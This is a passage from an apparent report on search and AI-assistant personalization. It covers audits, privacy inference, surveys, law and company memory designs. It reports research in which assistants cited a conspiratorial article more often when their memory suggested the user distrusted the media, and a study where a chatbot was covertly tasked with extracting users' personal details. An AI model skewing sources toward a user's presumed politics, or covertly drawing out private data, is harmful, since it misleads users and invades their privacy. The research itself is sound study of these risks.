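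*Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) provides stronger evidence of personalization. It describes 150 artificial users in 25 US cities who browsed and searched from October 2020 to February 2021. One-third visited liberal websites, one-third conservative ones, and one-third neither. Every day they all searched for the same popular election topics, such as "illegal ballots". On average, two users shared only about six of eight results (a Jaccard index of 0.58).

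Google ranked sites higher if a user had visited them before, even though the users weren't logged in. It also favored local news sites, so users in Democratic cities saw somewhat more liberal results than users in Republican cities. But a user's own politics made no measurable difference. Most of the partisan sites these users visited were too obscure to reach the first page regardless of browsing history, and the familiar sites that did move up were large and fairly centrist.

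The 0.58 overstates the effect of user profiles because it includes differences due to location and any noise. No two of these users were identical, so there was no control pair to measure it. Even so, the effect of visited sites conflicts with what Hannák and her co-workers found. These users had several months to build up a history and searched during an unusually busy period for news. The researchers think the volume of election coverage may explain why they found more personalization than some earlier studies, including a German project around the 2017 federal election in which volunteers donated their Google results. Google may also have changed its ranking in the meantime, which is a problem for every audit. Hannák and her co-workers warned that any particular finding might hold only for a short time.

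Some political searches draw most of their results from a few websites, which leaves little for a user profile to change. For *Searching for Elected Officials* (2025), Wan, Guo and colleagues searched for members of the US House of Representatives every day for four months, from every congressional district. Seven websites, including Wikipedia and Twitter, supplied 64.2% of the 302 million results.

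### What people see and what they choose

Even if search results differ little by party, people may still narrow their reading by clicking on what they agree with. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) used a browser extension, installed by volunteers, to save the results Google showed them during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. The researchers also recorded which results the volunteers followed and which sites they visited by any route. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2023, covered search results from 275 people in 2018 and 418 in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

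They gave each news site a partisan score, using a measure from *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search* (Robertson, Jiang and colleagues, 2018). A site scores −1 if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it and 1 if only Republicans did. The gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat was:

| News sites | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
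| Followed from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

For comparison, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* are 0.026 apart on this scale, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. Strong partisans therefore saw fairly similar news sources on Google, but the sources they read differed more. Similarly, unreliable sites appeared on 0.72% of the average person's results pages in 2020 but made up 1.86% of the news that person visited.

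The small gap in what Google showed people came largely from what they had typed and from characteristics such as age. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words in people's queries. A person's beliefs can thus affect their results without any profile, by influencing what they type.

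These results are good evidence against the idea that Google was showing partisans very different news. They don't isolate the effect of personalization, because the researchers had no unpersonalized version of each page for comparison. But the total difference was small, so profiles are unlikely to have had a large effect in one direction. The study covered only desktop computers and the first page of results. It also scored whole websites, so it would miss one person seeing a news site's opinion columns while another saw its reporting. Robertson told Quartz that independent researchers had done little work on the roles of choice and algorithms. A 2015 study that found choice mattered more than filtering on Facebook came from Facebook's own researchers.

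Self-selection may be stronger than many earlier studies suggested. Those studies often counted any visit of three seconds to a news site, including visits for sports or weather, which people have little political reason to avoid. In *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024) combined surveys with three months of browsing data from more than 7,000 people in the United States and five European countries. They separated out political articles and also looked at visits of at least two minutes. By this stricter measure, liberals and conservatives overlapped much less in their political reading, especially in the United States. But in every country, at least half of the participants never spent two minutes on a political article during the three months. Many people may be more likely to see hardly any political news than to see only one side.

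Personal choice and the algorithm's influence are hard to separate over longer periods. Someone may go straight to a partisan site today because a feed recommended it three years ago. A study lasting a few months counts this visit as the person's own choice and would miss a feedback loop that took years to develop. The same objection applies to a 30-day audit. This objection is a reason to be cautious about long-term effects, though not evidence that they are large.

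### Audits of feeds

Social media and video feeds can differ between people more than search results can, because no shared query limits what they show. Auditors have often studied these feeds with scripted accounts. On YouTube, for example, Haroon and co-workers gave accounts politically slanted viewing histories and tracked the recommendations that followed. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues argue that accounts following fixed rules behave too predictably to resemble people. They had a language model, GPT-4o, control 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election. Each account had one of 14 personas with a specified age, location and political outlook. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies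 or ignore it.

Each account used both the algorithmic feed and the chronological feed of accounts it followed. The researchers compared the two with

amplification = (share of posts in the algorithmic feed / share in the chronological feed − 1) × 100%

For example, right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the chronological feed, and the algorithm amplified them by 23.3%, to about 18.4%. The results differed by the politics of the account:

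| Type of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

Right-leaning accounts got something like a filter bubble, with more posts they would agree with and fewer they would disagree with. Left-leaning accounts got more right-leaning posts but no more left-leaning ones. Morosini and his co-workers therefore attribute the extra right-leaning posts to a general tendency of the algorithm rather than to personalization. That explanation fits the conservative shift in opinions in the 2023 trial on X.

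The researchers also changed the age, gender or location displayed on some accounts while keeping the accounts' behavior the same. Averaged over all personas, the effects were close to zero. But 26 of the 252 effects on individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and their directions varied. Search audits that report only averages can therefore miss real differences in treatment.

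The accounts were still artificial. All were new, and their instructions nudged them to act on at least one post in every five. The algorithmic feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison measures more than a change in ranking. Three weeks around an election may not represent the rest of the year.

### Sources chosen by an assistant that remembers the user

Search results changed little when an account clicked the same news site 24 times a day, but a language model can respond strongly to a single remembered sentence, as Hagar (2026) shows in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. He tested three OpenAI models and three Anthropic models on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a search tool returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that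 promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran 3,000 trials and paired each trial in which the assistant had a memory with one in which it had none, keeping the model, question and order of articles the same.

He measured political balance among the first three articles cited, as right-leaning articles minus left-leaning ones, divided by the number cited. Two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning article would score −0.33. Averaged over the six models, the effects were:

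| What the assistant remembered | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| The user likes to read a particular publisher | Publisher appeared among the first three sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100 |
| The user is a Republican | Balance moved right by 0.125 |
| The user is a Democrat | Balance moved left by 0.035 (not significant) |
| The user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the election | Balance moved right by 0.123, and 6.3 more answers per 100 cited the false or conspiratorial article |
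| The user is a college professor or a real estate broker | No significant change |
| The user keeps a houseplant | No detectable change |

A shift of 0.125 equals replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The effect may be weaker for Democrats because all six models already leaned left in their first three citations. The effects also varied widely between models. With the memory about distrust, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the OpenAI models never cited it. An answer might cite an article to correct it rather than endorse it.

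The large effect of naming a publisher is not necessarily harmful, since a person who likes a newspaper may be glad to see it cited. The effect of party is closer to what Pariser feared, because the user asked a factual question without requesting sources from one side. The memory about distrust is harder to interpret because it combines an attitude to the media with suspicion about the election, and either could have changed the citations.

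Hagar ran the models with an open-source program to control everything they received. Commercial assistants have their own instructions and select which memories to use for each question, so the effects in those products could be smaller or larger. Hagar also kept the search results the same, so the study could not show whether memories change what an assistant searches for.

People who use AI-generated answers also seem to choose much less of what they read. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), which analyzed a month of browsing by 900 people in the United States, reports that they clicked a source cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above many of its ordinary results, on only about 1% of visits. In the earlier Google studies, much of the partisan gap arose when people chose what to read from fairly similar results pages. That gap could shrink if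 everyone reads the same summary and few people click further. But if an assistant selects sources to match the user's stored political profile, it can reproduce the gap in its answer, and few readers will open the sources to check.

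## Leaks, surveys and court cases: what a profile reveals

The records behind a user profile can harm people even if no company uses them to change a search result. On 4 August 2006 the research division of AOL, then a large internet provider, posted about 20 million search queries on its website for academics to study. The queries came from more than 650,000 users over three months. AOL had replaced each account name with a number, but it used the same number for all of an account's queries, so anyone could read one person's searches from beginning to end.

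People search for their own names, their relatives and businesses near their homes. Reporters at *The New York Times* compared such searches by user 4417749 with phone book listings and identified the user as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who gave them permission to publish her name.

AOL took the file down within three days, but people had already copied it, and copies are still online. The company's chief technology officer resigned that month. An insider quoted in the press said AOL had also fired the researcher responsible and his supervisor. Users filed a class action in September 2006, and the parties settled it in 2013. Bloggers searched the file for strange or disturbing histories. User 927, whom they knew only by that number, became the subject of a play. The data Yandex released for its 2013 contest was safer because it contained no readable queries.

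The AOL case involved three harms that can also occur separately. Identifying a person means working out whose record it is. Inferring a trait means concluding something the person never stated, such as an illness or a political view. Exposing a trait means letting other people see it. A search engine doesn't need to identify a logged-in user, and it might correctly infer that she is pregnant without anyone else finding out. The harm may come only when an advertisement for cribs appears on a screen she shares with her parents. Removing names from a record makes identification harder but doesn't prevent inference.

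### Traits inferred from likes, browsing and text

In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed that a model could predict people's traits from their Facebook Likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* outlines their method. They built a table of 55,000 Likes, with a 1 wherever a user had liked an item. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, reduced the table to 100 components, each combining items that tend to appeal to the same people. The model predicted users' traits from these components. Given one gay man and one straight man, it could tell which was which 88% of the time. Given a Democrat and a Republican, it could do so 85% of the time.

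Guessing would be right half the time on such pairs, and finding the same people in a whole population is harder. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people have some trait, and a model correctly classifies 88% of those who have it and 88% of those who don't. It finds 44 of the 50 but also wrongly flags 114 of the other 950, so almost three-quarters of the people it flags don't have the trait. An advertiser might tolerate that error rate, but an employer or a police force that relied on the result would mostly be acting against people who don't have the trait.

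Predictions of traits that vary by degree are weaker. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) studied 2,623 Americans and found a correlation of up to 0.43 between actual income and income predicted from Likes and status updates, which accounts for at most about 18% of the variation in income. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* reports that a meta-analysis by Azucar and co-workers found correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 for the five main personality traits. These predictions may help a company choose advertisements for a large audience, but they describe individuals poorly.

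Search and browsing records support similar inferences. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a study that inferred age, gender, race, education and income from the browsing histories of 250,000 people. Another study predicted religion and political views from search queries, using a model trained on Facebook Likes. A company can therefore train a model on people who have stated their beliefs on one service and use it to infer the beliefs of people who have only searched on another.

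All these methods need training data in which the traits are already known. A general-purpose language model can make such inferences without any special training, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, demonstrated with 520 Reddit profiles. In one of their examples, a commenter complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 concludes that the person lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver. The researchers read all 520 profiles themselves and recorded every attribute they could work out, then compared GPT-4's first guesses with the answers they were reasonably sure of:

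| Attribute | Profiles in which the researchers found it | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 311 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 50 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 168 | 91.5% |
| Location | 251 | 86.2% |
| Age, within about five years | 149 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 79 | 71.6% |
| Education | 123 | 67.8% |
| Income bracket | 53 | 62.5% |

Overall, GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. These figures cover only the personal details that the researchers could work out themselves, because they had no way to check the model's other guesses. They chose forums where people were likely to reveal such details, but could still estimate income for only about one profile in ten. The Reddit users never confirmed any of the answers, so a guess counted as right if it matched the researchers' own conclusion.

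A second test avoids some of these problems. It used 1,900 Twitter users of known gender, drawn from a dataset with equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-4 correctly identified the gender of 90.2% of them. In an earlier competition on similar data, the best specially trained program reached 82.2%.

People could make such inferences long before language models, as the reporters who found Thelma Arnold did. Language models mainly reduce the effort required. Staab and colleagues spent about 112 hours labeling their profiles, and they estimate that GPT-4 can label them 240 times as fast and at 1/100 of the cost. A stalker or a government could therefore profile thousands of people whom nobody would previously have bothered to investigate.

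Conversations with chatbots may reveal even more, because they are longer and more personal than forum comments. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes. It did slightly better on demographic and economic facts (80.4%) than on mental health (74.6%). Real users may reveal different things, and the most common attributes in the synthetic conversations differed from those in a comparison set.

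A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues gave one chatbot the hidden task of finding out its users' location, age and sex. They simulated the users with GPT-4 and told them not to reveal any of these details. The chatbot's first guess was still right 59.2% of the time.

### What people say they want

In Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012), a survey of 2,253 American adults, 73% of search users said they would not be okay with a search engine tracking their searches to personalize later results. Asked separately about ranking results by past searches, 65% called it bad because it might limit what they saw, and 29% called it good because the results would be more relevant. Younger users were more favorable.

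Yet Google had been personalizing results by default for more than two years, and 83% of these search users said it was the engine they used most. Of those users, 91% said they found what they wanted always or most of the time when they used a search engine. Many probably did not know that their results were personalized. Only 38% of internet users said they knew of ways to limit what websites collected about them.

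Pew Research Center's wording may have increased the disapproval. The option to reject tracking gave a reason, "because you feel it is an invasion of privacy", while the option to accept it did not mention better results. Krause and Horvitz (2014), in *A Utility-Theoretic Approach to Privacy in Online Services*, used wording that favored sharing and got the opposite result. They asked people at Microsoft which personal facts they would share if it would "double search performance", and assured them that the search engine would use the information for one query and then discard it. They received 1,451 responses, and a majority agreed to share each fact on the list. The lowest figure was 52.6%, for whether the person had children.

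No profile in the studies described so far came close to doubling search performance, and search engines normally keep what they learn for longer than one query. The two surveys suggest that many people would accept a small disclosure for a large benefit but object to a permanent record kept for a benefit they may not notice. The Microsoft respondents also considered it more sensitive for a search engine to store even the general topics of the pages they visited than to know their city or year of birth.

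Surveys about chatbots show a similar mix of concern and heavy use. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 63.6% of 300 ChatGPT users agreed that they had privacy concerns about their ChatGPT conversations, although most used it at least weekly. In February 2026, about four in ten US adults told Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to search for information, and one in ten used them for emotional support. In a DuckDuckGo survey that year, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026). As in its test of Google, DuckDuckGo had an interest in the result, and it reported the answers of its 1,944 respondents unweighted.

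Researchers often call this gap between concern and behavior the "privacy paradox". *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) cites evidence that users accept more leakage in return for more useful answers, and that they share health details while withholding direct identifiers such as names. Withholding a name is a sensible precaution against strangers, but it offers little protection from the company that runs the chatbot if the user has logged in.

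The behavior is less paradoxical if people judge each use of their data separately. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations. Each participant rated about a dozen inferences. They picked half themselves, and the system chose the other half as sensitive. Participants rated 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

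Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Their average comfort with these was 1.74, compared with 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but expected. One woman did not dispute the conclusion that she might be socially isolated, but she was startled that the system had reached it from what she had written. Wrong inferences caused discomfort too. One participant had pasted a job description into ChatGPT, and the system treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

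Of the access factors Monteiro and colleagues measured, the recipient mattered most. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside services used it to act on the person's behalf. Even the nine participants with the strongest privacy concerns gave the provider 3.56. The study was small, and people who dread such inferences may not have volunteered to have a program read their chat history. Still, the results suggest that people worry more about exposure than about inference, and a single survey question about "tracking" cannot distinguish the two.

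### Rodriguez v. Google and European law

In 2025, a US jury in the class action *Rodriguez v. Google* found that Google had wrongly gathered analytics data from mobile users who had tried to block the collection, and ordered the company to pay $425 million. The class covers about 98 million people, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*, so the award comes to about $4.34 per person, or about $2.84 after the $146.8 million in lawyers' fees.

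Judge Richard Seeborg refused Google's request to throw out the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google*, 2026). Google then appealed, so the verdict is not yet final (MediaPost, *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict*, 23 September 2026).

The case is about collecting data against users' wishes, and it doesn't establish that personalized results harmed anyone. It matters for user profiles because companies, including those that offer AI search, rely on settings to show that people have agreed to data collection. In a separate case over location data, a federal appeals court upheld a settlement under which Google pays $62 million to lawyers and outside organizations and nothing to individual users. The court agreed that paying every class member would be "infeasible", according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Google Privacy Deal With No Class Payouts*.

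European law regulates profiles more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, defines personal data as any information about an "identified or identifiable" person. Staab and colleagues point out that this covers every attribute they tested. It would also cover a numbered search history like Thelma Arnold's, since someone could trace it to her. The regulation defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone's interests, health, behavior or other personal aspects. This definition closely fits search profiles.

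As adopted, the GDPR gives people the right to find out whether a company is processing their data and to get a copy. They can object to profiling, and a company must stop if the purpose is direct marketing. The law also protects them from decisions made entirely by machine if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, which reordering a list of hotels would rarely have. It also restricts the processing of data that reveals someone's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation.

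Inference makes these rights harder to use. A company that never asks about a person's health may still hold conversations from which a model could infer it. A copy of those conversations does not show the person what the model could conclude. Participants in the ChatGPT study had access to their own chat histories, yet many of the inferences surprised them.

### Keeping the profile on the device, or keeping less of it

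Teevan and her co-workers kept each profile on the user's own computer, partly because a company cannot leak a profile it never receives. This design ties the profile to one machine and makes its privacy depend on that machine's security, as Krause and Horvitz note. The search engine also receives every query. An on-device profile would have kept Thelma Arnold's email private, but AOL's log would still have contained her searches.

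A chatbot avoids this last problem only if the language model runs on the device, and users expect such a chatbot to be less helpful. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), local-only processing reduced the odds of a higher rating for expected helpfulness by about 69%. Some participants assumed that a local model would be less capable. Memory made people feel less protected, but it made the chatbot seem more capable of emotional support. One participant felt "heard because the chatbot has access to a backstory".

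Companies can also delete old data. The studies of search logs suggest that this would make personalized search only slightly worse, because adding more history soon brought little further benefit. Mainly, it would be harder for people to find pages they last visited long ago.

Another option is to record coarser data, such as a region instead of an address or topics instead of pages, but a combination of coarse facts can still identify someone. Krause and Horvitz had a record of which of 16 broad topics, such as arts, health or sports, each of 9,523 Microsoft search users had ever visited. Sixteen topics allow 65,536 combinations, about seven for every user, and a complete list of a person's topics was often enough to single them out.

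Removing revealing words from text only partly hides personal details. Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to delete names, places, dates, ages and amounts of money from the Reddit comments. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from 86%. For the attributes that were easiest for a human reader to infer, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For those that took more reasoning, it fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%, because the tool left slang and indirect clues in place. Deleting those too would remove much of what makes the text useful for a profile.

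### Choosing which facts to share

Krause and Horvitz proposed calculating which personal facts are worth sharing. They give any set of facts A a score:

score(A) = U(A) − λ × C(A)

U(A) measures how much the facts help, as the number of bits by which they reduce click entropy, the uncertainty about which page the person will choose. C(A) measures the loss of privacy, and λ sets how much that loss counts against usefulness. C(A) combines how sensitive people consider each fact with the chance that someone could identify the person from the facts.

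They measured this chance directly instead of using entropy for both sides of the calculation. Learning a searcher's gender reduces entropy by about one bit whether there are a billion possible searchers or two. With one man and one woman, that is enough to identify the searcher, but with a billion people it still leaves about half a billion candidates.

The following example uses invented figures. Suppose there are 64 equally likely searchers, each fact halves the number who match, λ is 5, and sensitivity is ignored:

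| Facts shared | U, in bits | People who match | Chance of a correct guess | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 1/64 | −0.08 |
| Has made this query before | 0.80 | 32 | 1/32 | 0.64 |
| Also: over or under 40 | 1.20 | 16 | 1/16 | 0.89 |
| Also: student or not | 1.35 | 8 | 1/8 | 0.73 |

With two facts, for example, the score is 1.20 − 5 × 1/16 = 0.89. A third fact adds only 0.15 bits but raises the weighted privacy penalty by 5 × (1/8 − 1/16) = 0.31, so the person should stop at two. Each new fact usually helps less than the last, because it partly repeats what the search engine already has. The privacy loss from each new fact usually grows, because fewer people share the whole set of facts. The best choice therefore tends to be a small set.

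With 31 possible facts, there are too many combinations to try them all. The program adds whichever fact raises the score most, removes any whose removal would raise it, and repeats until neither step helps. Under certain assumptions, this guarantees at least about a third of the best possible score.

Krause and Horvitz tested the method on 247,684 queries. They set λ to about 5.1, using the Microsoft survey to estimate how much better search would have to be before people would reveal their location more precisely. The program chose seven facts: whether the person had made the query before, whether they had visited the site before, whether they searched daily, whether it was a weekday, their age group, their interest in sports, and their type of internet address. It first added occupation, then dropped it because people considered it sensitive.

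These seven facts scored 0.83 and reduced uncertainty by about 1.4 bits, compared with 1.92 bits when the program ignored privacy. Demographic facts alone reduced uncertainty by 0.95 bits and scored only 0.30. The full list of topic interests scored −1.73, worse than sharing nothing, because it made people easy to identify.

The test included only queries that at least 30 people had made, and it measured how easily someone could pick a user out of this sample using the same data. An attacker with a phone book or a language model could do better. The gain in bits measures how predictable a person's choice becomes, not how much their results improve.

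Working out some of the chosen facts also takes more data than the facts reveal. Whether a query is a repeat, for example, is a yes or no, but answering it requires a record of past queries. A phone could keep that record and send only the answer. The search engine would then learn little from each request, but Krause and Horvitz warn that it could combine the answers from many requests to identify the person.

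## Company documents: how AI search and assistants use personal data

Krause and Horvitz's program selected only seven facts about a searcher, whereas AI companies now offer assistants that can draw on a person's email, photos, files and past conversations. Google's version, Personal Intelligence, connects its Gemini models to a user's data in other Google products. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude have assistant memory, which keeps information about a user between conversations and uses it in later answers. Most public information about how these systems work comes from the companies' own papers, help pages and announcements.

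### From stored data to an answer

A language model keeps nothing between conversations unless a program around it stores the information and supplies it again. The model works from the text it receives with each request, which must fit in its context window, the limit on how much it can process at once. Personalizing an answer therefore means choosing text about the user and adding it to the request.

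The simplest source is a list of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes how ChatGPT's memory began this way in April 2024. A user could tell ChatGPT to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and it would add the trip to the list. ChatGPT saved facts only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request, so it missed much of what people mentioned in passing. The list also went out of date, and its entries could contradict one another, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Thurrott.

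In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes down what may be useful later. If someone once mentioned liking Thai food, ChatGPT could take that into account when they asked what to have for lunch. The version released on 4 June 2026 keeps a summary and continually updates it as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

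An earlier version of Claude's memory combined a user's chats into one summary and updated it every 24 hours. Since 25 August 2026, Claude has instead saved short files on individual topics during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation starts with the new date.

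These memories are user profiles written in sentences, while the search engines' profiles were lists of weighted words. A high weight for "gluten" means that the word appears often in what someone reads, but a sentence can record that the person is allergic to it.

An assistant can also search the original records when it needs them. On paid plans, Claude can search a user's past chats and add relevant passages to the request, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Personal Intelligence does something similar with Gmail, Google Photos and other products. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a paper published by Google, explains that this requires careful selection because a person's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context window by orders of magnitude. The window holds a million tokens (words or pieces of words), so if the emails and photos came to 100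 million tokens, at least 99% would have to be left out.

Google calls its solution "context packing". The system finds personal data that seems relevant, condenses it, and puts the result into the context window. In the paper's example, a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent email for the hotel booking and the flight's arrival time, then looks for past restaurant reservations as evidence of the user's taste. It may also draw on saved places, photos, earlier Gemini chats, Google searches and YouTube history. It then uses this information to list recommended restaurants close to the hotel. The paper does not explain how the system selects what to condense or leave out, although an answer can depend heavily on that choice.

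The system must also decide whether a question calls for personal data. ChatGPT looks for personal context only when it is likely to improve the response, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Google separates general questions from personal ones, partly because retrieving personal data slows answers. Search researchers faced the same decision and could base it on click entropy, at least for common queries. Neither company explains what evidence its system uses to decide.

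### Where personal data can change an answer

Earlier search engines mostly used personal data to reorder a list of results, and users who distrusted the order could scroll down, whereas an assistant can use personal data at several points before the user sees anything.

Personal data can change the searches an assistant runs. OpenAI gives the example of using someone's location or diet to refine a web search for restaurants. This is query modification, so a wrong guess about the person can keep the assistant from finding good pages. Similarly, when someone asks Google's AI Mode about coats, it can find a flight confirmation in Gmail, work out that the person is going to Chicago in March, and suggest windproof coats from brands they prefer. AI Mode also uses what SiliconANGLE (2026) calls a fan-out mechanism, which splits a question into several searches, so a mistaken assumption about the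 trip could affect all of them.

Personal data can also influence which sources an assistant uses. In Hagar's experiment, models with a memory of the user's favorite publisher cited that publisher much more often, even though the search results were identical.

OpenAI's published pairs of answers, one written with memory and one without, show the effect on content most clearly. In one pair, a user asks for help planning a few free days in Singapore. The answer without memory recommends Chinatown, Little India and meals at hawker centers, the city's large food halls. The answer with memory gives a full day to a bird park and a night safari because the user enjoys wildlife photography. It ranks hawker centers low because the user dislikes cramped seating, and advises skipping the island resort of Sentosa. The user may well prefer the second plan, and can object to the reasons it gives. But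 an assistant can leave options out without saying so, whereas a re-ranked search result stays somewhere on the list.

Another pair of responses makes a stronger case for memory. The user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with an underwater camera. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it identifies the user's camera, housing and two kinds of flash, names a suitable trigger for one of them, and warns that no single trigger is likely to work with both. The correct answer depends on the user's equipment, so remembering that equipment improves the answer in a way someone could check. However, OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, and they don't show how often memory helps this much.

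Personal data can also affect how answers are worded. Google says in *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* that, for school accounts, Search may use a student's past science queries to make explanations more relevant to what the student is learning. Such tailoring can be unwelcome, and Google warns that an email about a job may lead Gemini to keep framing its answers around the user being a software engineer.

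These effects are harder to check than a re-ranked list. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Buttons For* (2024) reported that by December 2024 Google Search had begun to label some results as personalized and offer a link to the same search without personalization. A ChatGPT user can do something similar by repeating a question in a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized". But a language model often gives different answers to the same question even when nothing about the user has changed. To separate the effect of memory from this variation, a user would have to ask several times with memory and several times without, much as the search auditors used duplicate accounts.

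### The failures Google lists

Google's paper lists eight kinds of failure in Personal Intelligence, several of which search researchers had met in simpler systems.

The first is over-personalization, which Google also calls "tunnel vision". It means using personal information where it is irrelevant or makes the answer worse. Someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around coffee. Someone with a marathon coming up asks which socks to buy, and Gemini considers only running socks. The long-term topic profile in the MSN study had the same weakness because it applied a person's general interests to every query. In both systems, correct information about a person can have little to do with the question. The consequences can be worse with an assistant, which may plan a whole trip around one interest.

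Gemini may also mistake another person's preferences for the user's. In Google's example, Gemini finds a receipt for heavy metal concert tickets and suggests similar concerts, although the tickets were a birthday present for the user's brother. Tim Mayer's 2005 example of the country music CD was almost identical. Google adds that household members may share one YouTube account, just as they once shared a browser cookie. An assistant is more likely to avoid the mistake if another email mentions the brother's birthday, but it has to find that email and connect it with the receipt.

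Gemini might confuse dates, such as by treating a graduate program's deadline as past when it is still to come. This error has no close counterpart in search research, because a profile made of word weights or clicks contains no deadlines. Information can also become outdated, like the vacation searches that should have dropped out of a musician's profile after the trip. In an example from OpenAI, ChatGPT recommends takeout in Singapore to someone who has already gone home. The age of past queries made little difference to Bing's rankings, but age matters more when an assistant relies on a single fact. An old interest may still be partly right, whereas a location is wrong once the user has left.

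The same difference explains why major life changes are so difficult to handle. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has separated from. Yandex handled changing preferences by using only a few months of history, but a divorce can make even last week's records misleading, and there may be no email about it. An outdated search profile might rank a useful page lower without anyone noticing, whereas an assistant can state its mistake in words, which may hurt someone who has just been divorced or bereaved.

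An assistant can also err by treating a transaction as proof of what happened afterward. Gemini might recommend the next book in a series because the user bought the first one, even though they returned it the next day. Search researchers had a similar problem with people who clicked a page and left at once, and Bennett and colleagues excluded those clicks. An assistant could similarly look for a refund or cancellation before relying on a receipt.

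Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections as well. For example, a user says they don't usually eat steak, and a week later it suggests a steakhouse again. The nearest earlier counterpart is relevance feedback, in which a searcher's rejections counted only for the current search. Profiles based on implicit feedback often gave users no way to make corrections. To apply a correction, an assistant has to save it, retrieve it at the right time, and give it more weight than older evidence such as past steakhouse bookings. Google does not say which step fails, only that the problem often occurs with ambiguous requests.

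The remaining two failures are incomplete retrieval and misread relationships. A summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them because the system did not find the rest. Re-ranking has the same limit, since it cannot move up a page that the engine did not fetch. Gemini may mistake a mother for a grandmother or a sibling for a friend. Search profiles could not make this mistake because they did not represent families.

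Google had little reason to invent these faults, so the list is good evidence that they occur. But it gives no failure rates, so readers cannot tell whether tunnel vision affects one answer in ten or one in ten thousand. It also covers only what Google found and chose to publish. It does not include changes in the political balance of cited sources, which Hagar measured in models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

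The companies' evidence of benefits is just as selective. In Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search*, Robby Stein, who is responsible for the Search product, says AI Mode suggested sneakers from a brand he had recently bought, and he ordered them instantly. His purchase shows that the recommendation was persuasive, but he might have found a better pair without it.

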